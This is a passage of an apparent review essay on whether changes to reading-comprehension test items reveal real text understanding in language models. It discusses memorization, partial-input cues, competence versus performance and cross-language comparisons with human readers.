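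This requires access to the training data, so the study covers only eight open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. On six datasets, accuracy generally fell as similarity decreased. In the most extreme example, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.1% on BoolQ when similarity was between 0.9 and 1, and 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy fell much more gently on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles.

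A model can score 12.5% on yes/no questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because Wu and colleagues removed every question that the model could answer correctly without the passage. For the OLMo models, this removed between 36% and 61% of the BoolQ questions. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answers would score 0% on the rest. The low score suggests that OLMo often repeated those answers or replied "unanswerable", which the prompt allowed. Because 12.5% is exactly one in eight, the band may contain very few items.

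An edited passage might no longer contain the answer. To check, the researchers gave doctoral students equal numbers of items from each similarity band. The students' accuracy didn't consistently fall as similarity decreased, so damaged passages are unlikely to explain the general trend. For any model and dataset, at most 9% of the edited passages appeared word for word in the training data the researchers could search.

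The results are good evidence that small open models read familiar text better than unfamiliar text, but weaker evidence that the models had memorized the passages. This is because passages that differ greatly from other versions of their article may also be unusual in ways that make them harder for a small model but not for a doctoral student.

### Questions written from the news

Researchers can also write tests about events that happened after a model's training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this with their new sentence pairs, which they based on recent Wikipedia pages. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automated the process for news. Its software collects the previous day's articles, uses GPT-4.1 to write four-option questions about them, and discards any questions that GPT-4.1 labels unclear. On March 22, 2025, it produced 2,350 questions for about four dollars. The table shows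 accuracy with and without the article.

| Model | Without the article (%) | With the article (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 96.6 |
| o3-mini | 55.4 | 97.3 |

The models can't have memorized these questions, which were written after the models were trained. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64 points higher with the article than without it, so it must have used the text. The smallest models gained much less, so the questions weren't trivial for every model.

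GPT-4o's score of 60.0% without the article is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some questions are about old facts that the news repeated, such as the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed. In a sample of 200 questions, people judged 92% clear, but only 66% both clear and about something new. Models can also make good guesses about continuing stories. An article's date therefore doesn't guarantee that its contents are new to a model, so researchers still need to test the model without the article.

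The scores with the article also measure only a narrow kind of reading. GPT-4.1 was instructed to make each right answer a name, date, number or similar detail copied from the article. The question about Alice's letter requires working out why someone did something, but a model can often find a copied detail without doing that.

### When using knowledge counts as reading

As the story about the dog Rover showed, readers need some background knowledge to interpret a passage. It is hard to distinguish this from using knowledge in place of the passage. Suppose a passage reads "The lake froze overnight, so Ida left her boat and walked to the village." To explain why Ida could walk, a reader has to know that thick ice can carry a person. If the lake had not frozen, the same knowledge would lead to a different conclusion. This suggests a practical test, which counts knowledge as part of comprehension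 if it helps a reader get from the passage to the answer, so that a relevant change in the passage changes the answer, and as a substitute for comprehension if the answer stays the same whatever the passage contains.

By this standard, invented passages like those in *MemoReason* are a good compromise. They remove facts about particular people and events but preserve general knowledge, such as the fact that people are born before they die. By the same standard, an item can't provide evidence either way if its passage only repeats what everyone knows, because a careful reader and someone who ignores the passage will give the same answer.

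To tell reading apart from memory, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each passage with a slightly altered copy that lacks the key information. A model should answer the question when given the original and decline when given the copy. If it gives the right answer both times, it was probably relying on memory.

A model that rejects a false claim in a passage may still have understood it. In one of the contradicting passages from Basmov and colleagues, the Deutsche Mark is the currency of Germany now. A model asked for Germany's currency could reply "the Deutsche Mark", "None" or "the euro", and only the first counts as correct. But a model that replies "None" has probably understood the sentence. The models tested almost always found the answer in equally simple sentences about invented things, so they must have reacted to the falsehood. They failed to follow the instruction to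 answer from the text, which is different from misreading the text.

The answer "the euro" is more ambiguous. The model may have ignored the passage, or it may have read the passage and corrected its claim. Asking what the currency is "according to the passage" would help distinguish the two, because a model that had corrected the claim could still report it.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) uses an even less ambiguous test. A user writes "I believe that" followed by a true or false claim, then asks "Do I believe that?" about the same claim. The right answer is always yes. A model that answers no because the claim is false has made a reading error, confusing what the user believes with what is true.

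Rejecting a false claim in a passage is a reading failure only if the question is clearly about what the text says. By convention, exam questions usually are, and students are expected to answer from the passage even if they know it is wrong. Someone who gives a chatbot an outdated document and asks for Germany's currency may want the true answer instead. A multiple-choice test has no option for the most helpful reply, which would be that the document names the Deutsche Mark but Germany now uses the euro.

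## What a drop in accuracy, or the absence of one, allows one to conclude

A model that answers an original item correctly but gets the altered version wrong may still have understood the original, and one that gets every version right may still lack understanding. Writing out the inference from each result as an argument shows where it can go wrong.

### The argument from failure

1. A reader who understood the original item would also get the variant right.
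2. The model gets the variant wrong.
3. Therefore, the model did not understand the original item, even if it answered it correctly.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises can be false.

Whether a model's answer to an altered question counts as wrong depends on the answer key, which may itself be mistaken. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use both sentences of a pair by replacing the first sentence with one from a random other pair. Unrelated sentences should neither support nor contradict each other, so the right answer should become "neither". But when the researchers checked 50 altered pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions, "neither" was right for only 70% of them. SNLI's labels assume that both sentences describe the same person wherever possible,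 so a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard contradicts a person hiking with a big bag. A model that read every pair in this sample correctly would have been marked wrong on 30% of them, and the researchers left SNLI out.

Accuracy can also fall among readers who understand the text. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) asked people about sensible sentences and absurd ones, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". In one condition, people also had to solve sums that appeared between the words. With the sums, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% on absurd sentences and from 95% to 82% on sensible ones. Only 14 people remained after screening, so the exact figures are unreliable, but earlier psychological studies had also found that people under strain tend to answer according to what is plausible. These drops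 don't show that people can't understand simple English sentences. Results for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini shifted in the same direction when the models had to do sums, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100%.

A defender of the argument can weaken the first premise and say that a reader who understands will *usually* get the variant right. A failure is then evidence rather than proof. Let *h* be the probability that a reader who understands the item passes the variant, and *g* the probability that a reader who doesn't understand it passes anyway. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the reader understands by *h*/*g*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *g*). Some invented probabilities show how much the variant matters:

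| Variant | *h* | *g* | Effect of a failure on the odds | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound item, no usable cue | 90% | 25% | × 0.13 | × 3.6 |
| Damaged item, no usable cue | 50% | 25% | × 0.67 | × 2.0 |
| Sound item, cue points to the right answer | 90% | 85% | × 0.67 | × 1.06 |
| Sound item, cue points to the old, now wrong answer | 90% | 5% | × 0.11 | × 18 |

If the probability that a model understands text started at 50%, one failure on a sound item without cues would lower it to about 12%, while one failure on a damaged item would lower it only to 40%. One can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios across hundreds of items, because a single surviving cue could explain all the passes, and a single formatting problem could explain all the failures.

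The conclusion also goes further than the evidence. A learner of English who doesn't know the word "almost" can understand the sentence "Nora missed the last ferry" and still answer incorrectly when the text says she almost missed it. The error reveals a gap in the learner's English, but the learner still understood the original sentence. Ray Choudhury and colleagues note that teachers routinely talk about levels of understanding. If understanding comes in degrees, failing a variant shows that it is limited.

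The kind of wrong answer a model gives can show where its limitation lies. When encoders got the altered football reports wrong, they mostly repeated the answer they had given for the original version. This supports the conclusion that they made little use of words like "almost", which is a more modest but more informative claim than that they understood nothing.

### Competence and performance

A reader can also have an ability but be unable to show it on a particular test. Noam Chomsky called the ability "competence" and its use on a given occasion "performance". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone who compares people with machines should respect this distinction, as psychologists do when they study infants and animals.

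Babies stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall and may drop their toys because of poor motor control. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Nim's failure to learn grammar is better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak, because signing removed the most obvious obstacle.

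Firestone's machine examples are mainly about vision, but one resembles a multiple-choice test. Image classifiers confidently labeled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels look bizarre, but the classifiers had to pick from a fixed list. When people had to choose from labels such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance.

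Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to LLMs. They argue that researchers use it almost exclusively to explain away good scores and tend to take bad ones at face value. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's ability:

- The test may demand something extra. Asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence requires a judgment about grammar. Comparing the probabilities it gives the two sentences doesn't, and it often produces better results.
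- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It preferred "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more.
- Another process may interfere. A small network can develop a general method for a type of arithmetic while answers it memorized earlier still lower its score on new problems.

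*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to texts as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. But on reading tests, measuring probabilities can favor short or common phrases whether or not they are correct, and it probably contributed to DeepSeek-V3's low score on RACE.

An obstacle excuses a failure only if overcoming it isn't part of the ability in question. Replying in a particular format isn't part of reading comprehension, so a model that fails because of quotation marks around the prompt may still comprehend the text. Taking account of the word "almost" is part of reading comprehension, so overlooking it doesn't excuse a failure. The excuse should also be testable, since otherwise one could explain away any failure. If too little computation caused a failure,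 more computation should help, as it did for GPT-5.4-mini, which at high reasoning effort became far more consistent on reworded logic questions.

The distinction should apply equally to people and models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of dismissing people's mistakes as slips while counting models' mistakes against their competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation", measuring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Testing people on the same variants avoids this bias. People did far better than the encoders on the altered football reports, for example, so ordinary human fallibility can't explain the encoders' failures.

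### The argument from success

1. Only a reader who understands could get every variant right.
2. The model gets every variant right.
3. Therefore, the model understands.

The first premise is false if a surface cue survives the edits. In the random-sentence test of Elazar and colleagues, a model could score almost perfectly just by checking whether the two sentences share words, since random pairs rarely do. The same model would fail on pairs that share words but don't support each other. After training on altered items, RoBERTa passed AdvRACE's added-sentence test because it had learned to reject any option that the added text repeated.

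The second premise is a problem because nobody can test every variant. On Ray Choudhury and colleagues' comparison questions, RoBERTa-large's F1 fell only from 99.4% to 98.9% when the researchers swapped words like "earlier" and "later". But the training data had contained both words. When the researchers used comparative words that hadn't appeared in training, RoBERTa scored 77.2%, and the smaller BERT-base fell from 98.4% to 58.1%. If they had run only the first test, RoBERTa would have seemed to understand comparison.

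The researchers' conclusion that the models had only learned particular wordings fits BERT-base, which did little better than random guessing between the two names. But RoBERTa scored 77.2%, well above chance, so it had probably learned something more general, though incomplete.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, explain that no list of tests can be complete, because anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules for solving the task. Defenders of the argument from success can therefore claim only that understanding is the best explanation of the passes, not the only possible one. This claim is more convincing when the edits are more varied and less like the model's training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6's high score on passages with invented facts is a good example, because a single surface cue is unlikely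 to work for direct questions, arithmetic, dates and unanswerable questions alike. But the score doesn't show that Claude would do as well on every kind of text.

### What partial-input tests leave open

Similarly, researchers can't safely infer from low scores on partial-input tests that a dataset is sound, or from high scores that models trained on it don't really read, though both arguments have been made.

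Feng and colleagues showed how a dataset can pass a partial-input test and still be trivially easy. They added one code word to the first sentence of each SNLI pair and another to the second. The combination gave away the answer:

| | B in second sentence | D in second sentence | F in second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in first sentence | follows | neither | contradicts |
| C in first sentence | contradicts | follows | neither |
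| E in first sentence | neither | contradicts | follows |

Every row and column contains each answer once, so a single code word gives no information about the answer. A model that sees both sentences can use the code to get every item right without understanding English, but it can't do this from one sentence alone.

They then looked for natural cues of this kind. A version of BERT given only the second sentence of each SNLI pair got 70.1% right. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had missed. In one pair, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying". Given the extra word "camera", BERT correctly changed its answer to "contradicts", probably because children in SNLI's captions often smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this cue useless to people. A shrewd person might make the same guess, but without needing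 to understand the first sentence.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses a cue because the cue exists. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a person trained on items that allow cheating. A person who never sees the items' first sentences has to cheat, but one who sees the complete items might learn to do the task properly.

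To find out what RoBERTa did, they picked items that a model could solve from the last sentence alone or a simple program could solve from word patterns. They then edited the rest of each item so that a different answer became correct. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the second, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". After the edit, the girl sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the unchanged second sentence now follows from the first.

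A model that relied on the second sentence alone would usually have repeated the old answer and been wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, and about 75% of another 300 items in which an extra sentence makes a statement more or less likely. Srikanth and Rudinger report at least 70% throughout, but their table gives 42% for SNLI items whose answer changed from "neither" to "follows". Some items were also debatable, since the reported agreement statistic implies that a second researcher chose the intended answer for roughly 85% of the SNLI items. Even so, the results rule out that RoBERTa simply ignored the first sentence. The drop from 91% on ordinary SNLI items to 73% on the edited ones suggests that cues still influenced it.

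Elazar and colleagues replaced the first sentence of each item with a random one and found that the effect depended on the dataset. Encoders and similar models trained on RTE, a small dataset, changed their answer at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often kept an answer that the new sentence did not support. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of MNLI items when the prompt contained no solved examples, but on only 62% when it contained nine, although the examples raised its accuracy on ordinary items. It may have picked up MNLI's cues from the examples, or the examples may have helped it recall items from its training data.

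### Evidence from inside the model

A model's behavior alone often doesn't show how it reached its answer, so some researchers also try to trace what the answer depends on. Ray Choudhury and colleagues propose that a system has human-level competence at a task if it performs the task correctly, relies mainly on information that a competent speaker would find relevant, and continues to do so when the material changes in ways that wouldn't trouble such a speaker. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) similarly ties competence to performance that depends on the relevant properties of language and not on others.

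Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested whether encoders used relevant information by combining edits with two methods of measuring each word's influence on an answer. Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how the model's score for its answer changes. Integrated gradients estimate each word's influence from the network's internal calculations. For a question about which film came out earlier, the word "earlier" should matter more than words such as "which". The table shows how often each method confirmed that encoders relied on the relevant words in comparison questions.

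| Model | Integrated gradients (%) | Occlusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 |

The methods contradict each other. BERT-small, by far the least accurate of the five, looks best by integrated gradients and worst by occlusion. Integrated gradients may be unreliable here. Alternatively, BERT-small may have focused on the comparative words but used them crudely, as it got 87% of questions with the common words "earlier", "first" and "older" exactly right, and only 28% of the others. In that case, focusing on the right word would not prove that a model uses it correctly.

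The edits gave clearer results for pronouns. In one passage, the composer Górecki mentions having an aunt in Auschwitz. The researchers added a nephew and made the aunt his, so that "Who had an aunt at Auschwitz?" had a new answer. Edits like this lowered RoBERTa-large's score from 92.0% to 70.7% and BERT-small's from 67.2% to 29.4%. The encoders had evidently been using some method other than resolving the pronouns much of the time, but the researchers couldn't identify a simple one. Their best hand-written shortcut, which picked a name, place or date from the sentence most similar to the question, scored 21.5% on ordinary pronoun questions, while BERT-small scored 50.9%.

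Newer studies of LLMs try to explain particular mistakes. For example, the work of Yoon and colleagues on negated questions suggests that a model that answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain may have registered the "not" but given it too little weight. The answer alone doesn't show whether this happened or the model overlooked the word.

It is less clear what a comprehending model should look like inside. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't do the task as people do. By their standard, researchers should look for a general method rather than a humanlike one. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general method can add, whereas one that looks up memorized sums cannot. This standard seems compatible with Ray Choudhury and colleagues' condition about relevant information, since they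 also accept valid patterns that people hadn't noticed. A model that uses a pronoun's context in a way people don't could meet both standards, while one that relies on the habits of SNLI's writers would meet neither.

### From one test to all models

An altered test can support conclusions about the test, about one model's behavior on it, or about models in general, each requiring more evidence than the last. A high score without the passage is enough to show that a test contains clues or asks about familiar facts. To show that a particular model relies on those clues when it has the passage, researchers have to change the passage and see how the model answers. A claim about models in general requires many models and many kinds of text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared eight LLMs on several datasets and cautiously concluded that retained accuracy reveals more about the benchmark than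 about the model.

The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's study states that models for judging sentence pairs "can ignore context, but they don't". This is too general, because the experiments cover one model on two related datasets, and the MNLI results of Elazar and colleagues show that other models sometimes do ignore context.

In a more consequential example, *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and 480 native speakers the same 40 yes/no questions in 12 languages. A typical item reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the reader has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. Each question appeared three times, and each model took the whole test 40 times per language to match the 40 speakers of each language. The table shows estimated accuracy in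 six of the languages.

| Language | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Grok-3 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

The study gives good evidence that these models misread simple sentences. The test items use common words, native-speaking linguists adapted them, and people find them easy. Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 also answered repeated questions consistently, and in most languages more consistently than people did, so their mistakes weren't random.

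Moskvina and colleagues conclude that LLMs in general still fall short of human-like comprehension, even in languages with plenty of training data, and suggest that the cause may be a deeper limitation in how LLMs represent language. But all the questions follow one sentence pattern. Running a model 40 times gives more evidence about that model, not about others, and none of the three models was among the best available in 2026. In two cases, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, the models did not differ significantly from people.

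The conditions may also have favored people. The researchers replaced 39 participants, some of whom had failed attention checks or answered unusually fast or slowly. The models had to answer in one word, which earlier work had found helps LLMs on these questions but which leaves no room for written reasoning. The study also included no model that reasons at length before it answers. To defend the general conclusion, Moskvina and colleagues would have to show that such models make the same mistakes on a wider range of sentences.

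### What the disagreement is about

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, defend a more favorable view. Emily Bender and colleagues coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021, and people often use it to mean that LLMs merely reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. To test that claim, Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to LLMs in English, without examples of correct output. The rules required text that would be very unlikely in ordinary writing, so a model that relied only on familiar word patterns should have failed.

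One experiment gave GPT-4o a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt presented the pairs as parts of a new language and asked for a story in that language. Another contained the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. The rare pairs made up a median of 57% of the letter pairs in the invented language and 0.2% in the English story. A model that merely echoed its prompt would have used them about equally often in both.

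In a harder experiment, models had to translate between two invented systems with about 17 rules for vocabulary, tense, word order and punctuation. The correct output shared no symbols with the prompt. A version of Qwen that reasons before answering came much closer to the correct translations than the other models did, and occasionally got one exactly right. OLMo and Llama showed no clear sign of following the rules. All the models did worse on this task than on an easier translation task that used ordinary letters.

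Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that LLMs can form some abstractions based on meaning, not that they understand language as people do. A few clear successes are enough to support that claim, since it is hard to see how a model could follow 17 new rules without using what the instructions mean. But the results refute an extreme view, and a critic could accept them and still hold that LLMs usually rely on shallower patterns. The tasks also measure how well a model follows explicit rules, whereas someone reading a story has to work out which details matter without being told. To say more about reading, Zimmerman and colleagues would need to show the same abstraction in answers about ordinary passages.

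The two 2026 studies, both of GPT-4o, have compatible results. GPT-4o can use an unfamiliar instruction to produce improbable text, but it can misread a simple English sentence about who deceived whom. The first result is evidence that it has an ability, and the second that it doesn't use that ability reliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a model has a capacity.

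Millière and Rathkopf think such questions need experiments on one ability at a time, supplemented by studies of the model's inner workings. Their best evidence is that many apparent deficits disappeared under fairer conditions. In one case, people had beaten language models at sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback. When the models were given a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better. But Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a system could do under ideal conditions, so they still need a way to decide which conditions are ideal before seeing which ones produce a good score.

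Ray Choudhury and colleagues prefer to avoid the word "understanding" for current systems and ask whether a model finds its answers by valid methods. This replaces a vague dispute with questions that experiments can address, such as whether a model still compares dates correctly when the wording is new. But they have to explain how anyone can tell which method a model uses when the tools for identifying it disagree as much as theirs did.

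Bender and Koller argue that meaning can't be learned from text alone, and better scores on altered texts would not answer that objection. The other disagreements are largely about how reliably models use the content of a text, and for what range of texts. A single drop in accuracy can't settle these disagreements, but comparing results across many kinds of edit, with people taking the same tests, can narrow them.
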